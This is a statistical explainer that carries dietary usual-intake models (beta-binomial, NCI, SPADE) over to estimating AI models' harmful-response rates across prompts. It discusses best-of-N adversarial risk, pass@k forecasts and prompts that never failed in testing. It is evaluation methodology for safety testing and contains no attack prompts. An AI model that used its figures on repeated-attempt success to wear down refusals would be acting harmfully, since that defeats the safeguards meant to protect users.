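Several methods share the formula $T_i = p_i \times A_i$ but make different assumptions about how $p_i$ varies between people. The choice of assumption matters because two recalls per person give very little information about this variation. Suppose 35% of people eat a food on neither day, 30% on one day and 35% on both. These figures would arise if half the population ate the food on 82% of days and the other half on 18%. They would also arise if the probabilities followed a smooth U-shaped curve in which 14% of people eat the food on fewer than one day in ten, though nobody in the first population eats it that rarely. With only two recalls per person, a researcher could not determine which description is right however many people were surveyed, so the assumed family of curves has to supply the missing information.

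Iowa State's version for foods assumes the least about the shape. It lays out a grid of equally spaced probabilities $q_k$ from 0 to 1 and estimates what share $w_k$ of people belongs at each. The predicted share of people who eat the food on $l$ out of $m$ days is

$$\sum_k w_k \binom{m}{l} q_k^{\,l}(1-q_k)^{m-l},$$

and the method chooses weights that bring these predictions close to the observed shares. It then treats probability and amount as independent, which is wrong for most foods. According to Tooze, the software prints a warning not to use the method if the data show a correlation. It also cannot, the National Cancer Institute notes, take account of characteristics such as age or sex.

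Another option is the *beta-binomial model*, which draws each person's probability of eating the food on a given day from a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and whether its curve between 0 and 1 is humped, flat, lopsided or U-shaped. Given a person's probability, the number of days on which they eat the food follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Unlike the NCI model, this model needs no numerical integration, because the probability of each count has an exact formula.

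*Estimation of habitual intake of infrequently consumed nutrients* (Joseph, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares how the main methods handle the two parts and introduces the mixture distribution method.

| Method | Probability of eating | Amount on eating days |
|---|---|---|
| NCI | Logistic, with normal person effects | Normal after a Box-Cox transformation |
| Iowa State, foods version | Weights on a fixed grid | Normal after a power and, if needed, a fitted curve |
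| Multiple Source Method | Logistic regression for people who eat the food at all | Normal after a Box-Cox transformation |
| SPADE | Beta-binomial | Normal after a Box-Cox transformation |
| Mixture distribution method | Beta-binomial | Gamma distribution, no transformation |

The Multiple Source Method, from a European research consortium, can use a questionnaire to identify people who never eat a food. *The added value of food frequency questionnaire (FFQ) information* explains that SPADE, a free program from the Dutch public health institute, has a similar option.

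The methods often agree. *Comparison of two models for the estimation of usual intake* (2009) applied Iowa State's method and a beta-binomial model with normal amounts to three data sets. The models gave similar upper percentiles for two data sets and different ones for the third, where the amounts seemed to have several peaks. *Validation of the MSM and NCI Method for Estimating the Usual Intake* compared the Multiple Source Method and the NCI method with four weeks of recalls from Chinese adults, and found little difference between the two methods. Individual estimates for energy, vegetables and most nutrients were mostly within 30% of the four-week figure, but relative errors were larger for rarely eaten foods.

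### A simpler method from 2025

Joseph and colleagues wanted a method that would run in standard statistical software. They tested it on 120 children under five in the Indian state of Bihar, each with four dietary recalls over two seasons. The children's vitamin B6 and B12 intakes, including zeros, remained skewed after they applied Iowa State's transformation for nutrients consumed daily.

Their own method skips the transformation. It models positive intakes with a gamma distribution, which already has a long right tail, then pulls each child's average towards the group's on a log scale and converts the result back. A beta-binomial model estimates the child's probability of consuming the nutrient, and multiplying this probability by the adjusted average gives the estimated usual intake. The beta-binomial fitted the counts of consumption days at least as well as the other distributions they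 tried. For vitamins B6 and B12, the counts varied about 2.2 times as much as they would have if every child had the same probability.

The new method's results closely match those of Iowa State's foods method. The median usual intake of vitamin B12 was 0.38 micrograms a day with the new method and 0.40 with Iowa State's, and the share of children with inadequate intakes was 89.6% and 89.1%. But agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is accurate, and here both estimates of the mean look too low. The children's four recalls averaged 0.63 micrograms, and the correction should not change the mean. Yet the estimated mean usual intake was 0.47 with the new method and 0.50 with Iowa State's, 25% and 20% lower. A likely cause is that both calculations reverse the transformation without averaging over each child's days, a step the National Research Council also left out in 1986.

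A simulation in the same paper does not settle the matter. It gave 2,000 simulated people 15 recalls each and replaced a fixed share of the intakes with zeros, apparently at random. If so, these people did not differ in how often they consumed the nutrient, and a beta-binomial model is meant to capture such differences. When fewer than 60% of intakes were positive, both methods gave higher values than the 15-day means. The paper attributes this to the methods removing a downward bias caused by the zeros, but days without the nutrient are a real part of a person's diet, and an ordinary average already counts them correctly. The comparison used geometric means, which rise when a distribution narrows, so some of the increase may be a legitimate effect of removing day-to-day variation. That effect cannot explain why both methods gave lower values than the 15-day means when more than 70% of intakes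 were positive.

Joseph and colleagues call for testing on larger and more varied datasets. Their method does not yet handle characteristics that affect the probability of consumption, or numbers of recalls that differ between people.

The probability part can also be estimated without daily amounts. In *Usual dietary intake estimation in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, Wawro, Gastell and colleagues (2026) used up to four short lists per person, on which participants ticked the foods they had eaten the previous day but did not record how much. The researchers estimated each person's probability of eating a food from these lists and a questionnaire, using an adapted Multiple Source Method, and took the amounts from a separate national survey. They expected differences in usual intake to depend more on how often people eat a food than on portion size. They produced estimates for 152,304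 people. In a comparison with a slower model that combines logistic and linear regression with person effects, the correlation was at least 0.97. The quicker method can evidently replace the slower one, but the accuracy of both is harder to establish because the researchers had no gold standard for a person's true probability of eating a food.

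## The same model for prompts and harmful responses

A food model needs two parts because people differ in how often they eat a food and how much of it they eat. With a judge that answers only yes or no, a harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Every failure then has the same size, so $A_i = 1$ and the usual intake $T_i = p_i \times A_i$ becomes the prompt-level rate $p_i$. The Box-Cox transformation, the portion effects and the conversion back to grams are no longer needed, which leaves only the probability part.

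The NCI method's logistic model could be used for this, but AI researchers have mostly tested the beta-binomial, which has been used before to assess rare exposures. *Modelling of Usual Nutrient Intakes*, a study of young Dutch adults, took its beta-binomial model from work on the risk of exposure to chemicals in food.

Assume for now that the judge never errs, since mislabelled responses need a correction of their own.

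### The likelihood and its fit

If prompt $i$ has rate $p$ and its responses are independent, the number of harmful responses among $m$ follows a binomial distribution. Nobody knows $p$, so the model averages the binomial probability over all possible rates, weighted by the beta density:

$$\Pr(x_i = y) = \int_0^1 \binom{m}{y} p^y (1-p)^{m-y}\, \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\, dp = \binom{m}{y} \frac{B(\alpha+y,\; \beta+m-y)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

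$B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes the density's total probability 1. The integral is easy because multiplying the binomial term by the beta density only adds exponents, which gives another beta curve.

For $n$ independent prompts, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

$$L(\alpha,\beta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \binom{m}{x_i} \frac{B(\alpha+x_i,\; \beta+m-x_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

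Maximum likelihood chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. A computer finds them numerically in about a second, since no formula gives them directly. If prompts have different numbers of responses, $m_i$ replaces $m$.

The mean of the fitted distribution, $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the usual rate. The sum $\alpha+\beta$ determines how much prompts differ. The variance between prompts is $\sigma_b^2 = \mu(1-\mu)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, and the average variance of a single response within a prompt, $\sigma_w^2$, is $\alpha+\beta$ times as large. The sum is therefore the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance. Nutritionists estimate the corresponding ratio for diets from repeat recalls, and estimating it here also requires repeated responses to the same prompt. With one response per prompt, the probability of a failure is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$,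 so any pair of parameters with the same mean fits equally well.

### A test with 1,000 prompts

Suppose the prompt-level rates follow a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4.95$. The usual rate is $0.05/5 = 1\%$. A tester who samples five responses to each of 1,000 prompts should expect 50 failures.

The chance that a prompt shows no failure is a product of five fractions:

$$\Pr(x_i = 0) = \frac{4.95}{5}\cdot\frac{5.95}{6}\cdot\frac{6.95}{7}\cdot\frac{7.95}{8}\cdot\frac{8.95}{9} = 0.963.$$

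For one failure, the formula gives

$$\Pr(x_i = 1) = 5 \cdot \frac{0.05 \times 4.95 \times 5.95 \times 6.95 \times 7.95}{5 \times 6 \times 7 \times 8 \times 9} = 0.027,$$

where the leading 5 counts the positions at which the failure can occur. The other counts follow in the same way.

| Harmful responses out of 5 | Expected prompts | Naive rate | Best estimate for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 963 | 0% | 0.5% |
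| 1 | 27 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 40% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 30.5% |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 80% or 100% | 40.5% or 50.5% |

The naive estimate puts 3.7% of prompts above a rate of 1%, because a single failure in five already counts as 20%. To get the true share, the tester adds up the beta density above 0.01:

$$\Pr(p_i > 0.01) = \int_{0.01}^{1} \frac{p^{-0.95}(1-p)^{3.95}}{B(0.05,\,4.95)}\, dp = 12.2\%.$$

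At the other end, the naive estimate puts 0.27% of prompts at rates of 60% or more, but the true share is 0.02%. As with whole grains, the naive estimate is too low at a low threshold and too high at a high one. About 87 of the roughly 122 prompts with true rates above 1% show no failure in the test.

The distribution also gives the chance that a randomly chosen prompt produces at least one harmful response in $k$ tries:

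$$1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

For 100 tries, this chance is 14.6%. Applying $1-(1-x_i/m)^{100}$ to the naive rates gives only 3.7%, because the formula assumes that a prompt with an observed rate of zero never fails, however many times someone tries it. Assuming that every prompt has the same 1% rate gives 63%, a larger error in the other direction.

All these figures treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as known. With real data the tester has to estimate them from the counts, and here only about 37 of the 1,000 prompts show any failure. The usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.017 for $\alpha$ and 1.8 for $\beta$. The estimated share of prompts with failure rates above 1% then has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so an estimate of 12.2% would have a 95% interval from about 7% to 17%. This interval still assumes that the rates follow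 a beta distribution.

### The estimate for one prompt

The last column of the table comes from combining a prompt's own result with the distribution for all prompts. Before the test, the tester knows only that $p_i$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $y$ harmful responses out of $m$, it follows one with parameters $\alpha+y$ and $\beta+m-y$, and its mean is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\alpha+y}{\alpha+\beta+m} = \frac{m}{\alpha+\beta+m}\cdot\frac{y}{m} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+m}\cdot\mu.$$

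The second form is a weighted average of the prompt's observed rate and the usual rate. In the example, $m$ and $\alpha+\beta$ are both 5, so each estimate lies halfway between the two rates. The weight on the observed rate equals $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m)$, the same fraction that gives the best individual prediction in the dietary model.

These estimates have the same weaknesses as their dietary counterparts. Nine in ten prompts with one failure out of five have true rates between about 0.7% and 29%, so the estimate of 10.5% may be far from the true rate of any one of them. Counting the estimates above 1% gives 3.7% of prompts, which is no better than the naive method, because all 963 prompts without a failure get the same estimate of 0.5%. The fitted beta distribution is the right basis for estimating how many prompts exceed a threshold.

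### Tests against thousands of recorded attempts

Researchers can sample the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times, so they can estimate its true rate much more accurately than nutritionists can estimate a person's usual intake. To test the beta-binomial, they fit it to a few of the responses and compare its predictions with the full record. In most such tests, researchers predict *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. A success can be a correct answer or, in a safety test, a harmful response.

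*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) showed that a beta distribution of failure probabilities could reproduce published pass@k curves for mathematics and programming. However, Levi fitted the complete curves, which is easier than predicting them from a small sample.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared the beta-binomial with two older methods of predicting pass@k at large $k$. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per dataset, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests, and fitted the beta-binomial to a small part of them. One older method extends a straight line fitted to the logarithms of pass@k and $k$, and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The other sorts the observed success shares into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins.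 It consistently predicted too few successes at large $k$, which the researchers attribute to its bins being wider at low success rates. The beta-binomial's predictions came closest to the recorded results across models and datasets.

In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the beta-binomial predicted pass@1000 with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binned method. The test favored the beta-binomial because the researchers drew the success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, so the model's assumption of a beta distribution was exactly right.

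Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they collect samples. At each step they sample from the problem with the fewest successes so far, because problems with low success rates determine pass@k at large $k$. Problems therefore get unequal numbers of attempts, which the beta-binomial likelihood can handle. On the real data, the researchers could not separate the benefit of this sampling from that of the better fit. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, later used the same beta-binomial approach to adjust predictions for mathematics questions, which brought the predictions closer to observed success over up to ten attempts.

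*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering 104 pairs of a model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per question. Using five trials per question, the researchers fitted either one beta distribution or a mixture of several, then predicted results over 60 attempts. They averaged the errors for two quantities: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60.

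| Benchmarks | Pairs | Questions in each | Naive error (points) | Beta model error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first set | 80 | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, second set | 20 | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level questions | 4 | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The model's error is smallest on the benchmark with by far the most questions. This is probably because more questions make the shape of the distribution easier to estimate, though the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the models tested. If a success is a harmless answer, the chance that all attempts succeed is the chance that the AI model answers harmlessly all 60 times it is given the same prompt.

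The beta model loses its advantage once there are enough trials to measure the target directly. If a prompt has $y$ successes in $m$ trials and $k$ is no larger than $m$, a tester can calculate how often a random choice of $k$ of those trials would include at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{m-y}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

This estimate is unbiased for any distribution of rates. When $k$ was at most $m$, its average error for pass@k was 0.88 points on the first mathematics set, compared with 1.72 for the beta model. On the graduate-level questions, the errors were 0.10 and 0.20 points, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the direct estimate, because the 80-trial reference uses the same formula and includes the sampled trials. But Tironi and colleagues reasonably recommend the direct estimate when $k$ is at most $m$, and the beta model when $k$ is larger.

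They also calculated 95% intervals. On one 30-question benchmark with five trials per question, all 60 intervals (three for each of 20 models) contained the reference value, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average. Such high coverage is not surprising, because the intervals allow for variation in which questions the benchmark includes, while the reference uses the same 30 questions.

Tironi and colleagues also applied their method to different wordings of the instructions, instead of different questions, to estimate how a model's accuracy varies with phrasing. Measuring every wording on every question requires many answers. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, they used only 300 answers spread over 100 wordings, about three per wording. Their estimated distribution of accuracy differed from the complete results by an average of 3.68 percentage points, compared with 8.53 for an existing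 method that also uses only the answers. Over three benchmarks and five sample sizes, their error was on average 46% lower than that method's. A version of the existing method that also uses information about the texts did better than theirs on one benchmark and on MMLU with larger samples. A safety tester could use the same approach to estimate how much a failure rate depends on phrasing.

### Evidence from harmful responses

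Most of these tests concern correct answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on harmful responses in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 159 harmful requests in 12 settings, each a combination of a prompting method, a model and a judge, and recorded 10,000 attempts per request in every setting.

Their estimator relies on how the beta-binomial behaves at large numbers of attempts. The share of requests with no harmful response in $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, ten times as many attempts cut that share by 90%, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ they cut it by only 11%. The researchers fit $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood and start from the measured share $S_n$ of requests with at least one harmful response in $n$ attempts:

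$$\hat S_N = 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

Starting from a measured value removes the need for $\beta$ and corrects some of the error if the beta shape is slightly wrong.

With 100 attempts per request, the estimator predicted the share after 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the naive calculation. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66. The largest error was about 6 points, with a predicted share of 82.5% and a measured share of 88.6%. According to Feng and colleagues, the remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are worse for a safety test.

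The test is limited evidence about rare harms. The fitted parameters imply average harmful-response rates between about 3% and 68% per attempt, all well above the 1% in the worked example. The researchers used two older models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and a single set of requests. They also measured accuracy against the same judge's labels on more attempts, so the test would not detect an error shared by all of that judge's labels.

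There is little other work on harm. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies Bayesian estimation to refusal rates on harmful prompts, using yes-or-no labels based on refusal phrases and manual checks. Kazdan and colleagues included harmful requests, but with 10,000 attempts per request they could not measure rates below about one in 10,000. They caution that AI companies need forecasts over far more attempts than they could test.

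### When responses or prompts are not independent

The binomial part assumes that responses to the same prompt are independent and equally likely to be harmful. This holds if the tester sends the prompt in a new conversation each time and changes nothing else. It fails if the attempts are successive turns of one conversation, if the system remembers earlier attempts, or if a user changes the prompt after each refusal. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods from their model.

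If a tester collects all five responses to each prompt in one session with a shared memory, the responses will resemble each other more than responses from separate sessions would. The statistical model cannot distinguish this resemblance from a real difference between prompts, so it overestimates the variation between prompts. Similarly, when people eat leftovers, their dietary recalls from consecutive days resemble each other more, and the model overestimates the variation between people.

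Levi proposes treating dependent attempts as a smaller number of independent ones. The number of effective attempts is $\sum_{i=1}^{k} i^{-\kappa}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means that later attempts add less. With $\kappa = 0.5$, 100 attempts count as about 19 independent ones. This model fits the published pass@k curves about as well as the model with independent attempts and varying difficulty, so a good fit to such a curve is not evidence that attempts are independent.

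Responses to different prompts are not repeats either. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a similar mistake in code evaluation, where testers put the number of test cases for one program into a formula meant for independent attempts at the same task. Repeated labels from one judge also do not count as repeats, because they add no new responses and tend to share errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), treating such labels as independent on one benchmark produced intervals about twelve times narrower than those from a beta-binomial model. The intervals that assumed independence missed the false acceptance rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings tested.

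The prompts may also be related. If a developer writes 100 requests and rewords each one ten times, the 1,000 resulting prompts could carry little more information than the original 100. The likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, which makes the standard errors too small. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a model that accounts for this by grouping similar prompts into clusters.

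### When the beta shape is wrong

A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it cannot describe every set of prompts. In many tests of correct answers, the distribution is U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ far below 1, so a model solves most problems nearly always or nearly never. Differences between problems made up about three quarters of the variance in a single result, compared with one sixth in the worked example above. A beta distribution can take this U shape, but it is harder to fit to a population with humps in the middle.

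The invented test set at the start, with 900 prompts at a 1% failure rate and 100 at 30%, is such a population. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance puts 12.4% of the prompts above a 10% failure rate. The true share is 10% and the naive estimate with five responses was 12.7%, so a single beta would hardly improve on the naive estimate.

With only a few responses per prompt, as with two recalls per person, we may be unable to tell that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. An alternative to the beta distribution from the worked example is a population with only three failure rates: 96.05% of prompts fail 0.24% of the time, 3.71% fail 17.4% of the time, and 0.24% fail 50.7% of the time.

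| | Beta distribution | Three rates |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected prompts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures out of 5 | 963, 27, 7, 2 | 963, 27, 7, 2 |
| Prompts with a true rate above 1% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries | 14.6% | 24.7% |

The two populations give the same expected counts, so a tester with five responses per prompt could not tell them apart, however many prompts the test included. Tironi and colleagues explain that counts from $m$ trials depend on the distribution only through its first $m$ moments, the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^m$. These two populations have the same first five moments. The figure of 12.2% is therefore partly an assumption. The beta distribution in this example also implies that half of all prompts fail less than once in eight million tries, which no test of this size could confirm.

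A mixture of beta distributions is more flexible:

$$p_i \sim \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, \text{Beta}(\alpha_h, \beta_h), \qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h = 1.$$

Each component can describe one kind of prompt, such as blunt requests that the model nearly always refuses or disguised ones that often succeed. Two narrow components would describe the set of 900 and 100 prompts almost perfectly. But a mixture of $H$ components has $3H-1$ parameters, and at most five parameters can be identified from five responses per prompt, which limits the mixture to two components. Tironi and colleagues selected the number of components, from one to four, using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They selected a single beta in 95% of fits. On the 3,600 graduate-level questions, they always selected one component with five trials per question, but two or more in 75% of fits with at least 35 trials per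 question. A single beta may therefore be selected because the data are too sparse to detect more components.

Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, counted how many of 11 language-model judges labeled each item correctly. The counts peaked near 0 and near 11. A mixture of two beta-binomials fitted both peaks, while a binomial distribution, which has only one, fitted badly. But a single beta-binomial with both parameters below 1 also peaks at both ends, so the peaks alone do not show that a mixture is necessary.

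Feng and colleagues tested whether the beta distribution fit in the 12 settings with harmful requests, and it passed in nine. For the other three, they cite borderline results or too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. With 159 requests per setting, these tests would miss moderate departures from the beta shape.

Prompts that can never fail are a particular problem, because a beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of failing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which models question-level accuracy with a beta distribution, suggests that the fit would improve if questions that all models fail had a rate of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented set in which half the problems have a success rate of 30% and the other half are impossible, so pass@k cannot exceed 50% however many attempts a model gets. With few attempts per problem,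 the beta-binomial cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast is too high. A tester can allow for never-failing prompts by adding a spike at zero to the distribution, but five harmless responses to a prompt are little evidence that it belongs there.

### When severity matters

With a yes-or-no label, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions count as the same failure. If the judge instead rates severity, for example from 0 for harmless to 4 for most harmful, each harmful response again has an amount. The tester then needs both parts of the dietary model, one for how often a prompt leads to any harm and one for how severe the harm is when it occurs.

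An average severity score mixes these two quantities. A prompt that leads to harm of severity 1 in 20% of responses has the same average score, 0.2, as one that leads to harm of severity 4 in 5%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares harmfulness ratings across eight model releases, therefore shows refusals separately from the ratings. Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores. A reader could not determine from the scores alone how harmful the models' responses are when they don't refuse.

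The dietary amount model would need changes to work for severity, because it assumes that positive amounts become normally distributed after a transformation, and a scale with only four positive values cannot meet that assumption. Severity levels are also ranks, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. For future work, Feng and colleagues suggest a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution from two outcomes to several. Each prompt would have its own probability for every severity level, with no need to treat the levels as quantities.

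But a Dirichlet distribution also implies that how often a prompt fails is unrelated to the mix of severities among its failures. Iowa State's method makes a similar assumption, which is wrong for most foods. It could be wrong for prompts too, if prompts that often get past a model's refusals also tend to draw out more complete instructions.

Checking this would take far more failures than a typical test produces. Only prompts with at least two failures show how much severity varies between responses to the same prompt. The worked example, with its 5,000 responses, would yield about ten such prompts. For the dietary model, Tooze recommends at least 50 to 100 people with two days of consumption.

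## Prompts that never failed in testing

In the worked example, 963 of 1,000 prompts produce no harmful response in five tries. Some of these may be *never-failing prompts*, whose true rate of harmful responses is zero, and others may fail once in a hundred or once in a million tries. Five harmless responses are very weak evidence about which is which. Suppose half of a set of prompts never fail and the other half fail 1% of the time. A prompt that fails 1% of the time still produces five harmless responses in five tries 95% of the time, so this result raises the probability that a prompt never fails from 50% to only 51%. Three hundred harmless responses would raise it to 95%, but if the second half failed once in 10,000 tries, they would raise it to only 51%.

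A language model's rate of harmful outputs on a prompt is rarely exactly zero, because any response can occur if the software draws from all possible next pieces of text. The rate can be exactly zero only if the settings discard unlikely pieces or always choose the most likely one. In practice, a rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero, and a tester needs to know how many of the prompts that never failed have rates that low.

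Whether these prompts can ever fail does not affect the estimate of the usual rate, because the plain average is unbiased either way, but it does affect forecasts over many attempts. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each try will almost certainly produce no failures in a test with five responses, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

### Why more prompts cannot settle it

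With two responses per prompt, a prompt can show zero, one or two failures. Write $E[p]$ for the average of the prompt-level rates and $E[p^2]$ for the average of their squares. The probabilities of the three counts are

$$\Pr(0) = 1 - 2E[p] + E[p^2], \qquad \Pr(1) = 2\big(E[p] - E[p^2]\big), \qquad \Pr(2) = E[p^2].$$

These formulas use nothing else about the distribution of rates. The probabilities of counts out of $m$ likewise depend only on its first $m$ moments, because $\binom{m}{y}p^y(1-p)^{m-y}$ is a polynomial of degree $m$ in $p$. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this limit to a 1963 paper.

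Two different sets of prompts can therefore produce the same test results. In one, the failure rates follow the beta distribution from the worked example. In the other, 94.3% of prompts never fail and the remaining 5.7% fail 17.5% of the time.

| | Beta(0.05, 4.95) | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Never-failing prompts | 0% | 94.3% |
| Mean rate, $E[p]$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second moment, $E[p^2]$ | 0.00175 | 0.00175 |
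| Expected prompts with 0, 1 and 2 failures out of 2, from 4,000 | 3,927, 66, 7 | 3,927, 66, 7 |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 1,000 tries | 24% | 5.7% |

A tester with two responses per prompt could not tell these descriptions apart even with a million prompts, although one implies four times as many eventual failures as the other. With a third response per prompt, the expected counts would differ, but so slightly that the tester would need roughly 30,000 prompts to distinguish the descriptions reliably.

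The two-group population has the largest share of never-failing prompts that is consistent with two responses per prompt. For any distribution, the share of prompts that can fail is at least $E[p]^2/E[p^2]$, which is 5.7% here, so with two responses per prompt the share that never fail could be anywhere from 0 to 94.3%. With five responses per prompt and the same beta distribution, the upper limit falls only to 90.6%. At that limit, 9.4% of prompts will fail at least once in 1,000 tries, compared with 24% under the beta distribution and more than 90% in the population with three failure rates, which also matched the beta distribution's expected counts out of five.

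More responses per prompt do help. Ye and Bickel give an upper limit for the average gap between the distribution of observed shares and that of the true rates. Applied to prompts, this limit is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of responses per prompt and the second with the square root of the number of prompts, so adding prompts reduces only the second.

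The usual workaround is to assume that the distribution of rates has a shape with few parameters. According to *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), a population made up of $G$ groups, each with a single rate, has $2G-1$ unknowns. Two groups therefore have three unknowns, but two tries give only two equations. Fixing one group's rate at zero removes an unknown and gives a unique answer, 94.3% in the example, but that answer depends on the assumption that all other prompts share one rate.

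A more flexible version combines a spike at zero with a beta distribution. If $\pi$ is the share of never-failing prompts, the probability of a clean result is

$$\Pr(x_i = 0) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta+m)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

This model has three parameters, so it needs at least three responses per prompt, and far more for a useful estimate of $\pi$. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) finds the same dependence on moments in estimates of how many individuals a series of surveys missed.

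### How nutritionists handle people who never eat a food

The National Cancer Institute acknowledges that a few recalls cannot reliably separate people who never eat a food from people who eat it irregularly. Without other information, its method does not estimate the share of people who never eat a food. *BIKE*, which presents a model for microbes and chemicals in food, takes the same approach. It assumes that everyone eats every food at least occasionally, because estimating the share who never do could require many diary days per person.

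Dietary researchers can often use common sense where data are missing. Zhang and colleagues left never-consumers out of their model of children's diets partly because almost all children sometimes eat whole fruit, even though 40% of the one-day reports contained none. They add that if they were wrong, their estimated diet scores would be too high, and a larger share of children would have alarmingly poor diets than they reported. A tester has no comparable everyday knowledge about which prompts can fail.

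*Allowing for never and episodic consumers when correcting for error* (2011) extends the dietary model to include a separate group of never-consumers. It adds a third part, the probability that a person ever consumes the food. In the *Supplementary material to* that paper, Keogh and White (2010) tested the model on simulated seven-day drinking diaries, with 25% of the people never drinking. The table gives the average estimate of this percentage over 500 simulated surveys.

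| Simulated survey | 2 records each | 4 records each | 10 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, model correct | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 people, more extreme differences in how often people drink | 21% | 28% | 28% |
| 1,000 people, skewed differences in how often people drink | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| 1,000 people, slightly wrong transformation of amounts | 6% | 24% | 25% |

With two records per person, the estimated share of never-drinkers is too low on average even when the model is correct. In the surveys of 1,000 people, it also varied by about 10 percentage points from one survey to the next. In the last row, the researchers transformed the amounts with a power of 0.3 instead of 0.25. That small mistake has nothing to do with how often people drink, but it reduced the estimated share to 6%.

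The number of parameters probably explains this sensitivity. Two yes-or-no observations per person cannot determine the share of never-drinkers together with the mean and spread of everyone else's drinking frequency, so the missing information has to come from the amounts people drank. A judge's yes-or-no labels include no amounts, so the corresponding model would have no unique solution for prompts with two responses each.

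Four records per person seem to be enough in the table because drinkers are easy to recognize. A typical drinker in the simulation has some alcohol in about nine weeks out of ten, so they would almost never have four empty diaries. However, a prompt with a 1% failure rate produces no failures in four tries 96% of the time. Even for drinkers, more records do not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. In the second row, the estimate is 28% with either four or ten records.

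Keogh and White also fitted the model to one or two real diaries from each of 17,392 people in EPIC-Norfolk, a British cohort study. The model estimated that 12% never drink, but about 21% reported no alcohol on questionnaires. Some occasional drinkers may have answered "none", or the model may have underestimated the share of never-drinkers, as it did in the simulations. The 2011 paper's extended model also uses the questionnaire answers, which improves the estimate when there are few diaries.

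The share of never-consumers hardly matters for some purposes. Keogh and White simulated a link between alcohol and disease with a true coefficient of 0.405. Using two records per person, they estimated it as 0.408 with a model that included never-drinkers and 0.404 with one that didn't.

### What a questionnaire added

Cloë Ost and colleagues, in *The added value of food frequency questionnaire (FFQ) information*, measured how much identifying people who never consume a food improves an estimate. They used the Belgian food survey of 2004, which combined two recalls with a questionnaire that included the answer "never". They chose water, cheese and fat spread, which 1.9%, 6.7% and 31.7% of respondents said they never consumed.

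The researchers first fitted SPADE, the Dutch program with a beta-binomial model, to the people who consumed each food. From the fitted model they simulated a new survey with two recalls per person and, separately, 15,000 people with 1,000 days each, whose intakes served as the true values. They added never-consumers, with intakes of zero, to both. Then they ran SPADE on the simulated survey with and without information about who never consumed the food.

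| Usual intake in grams a day | Without questionnaire | With questionnaire | Simulated truth |
|---|---|---|---|
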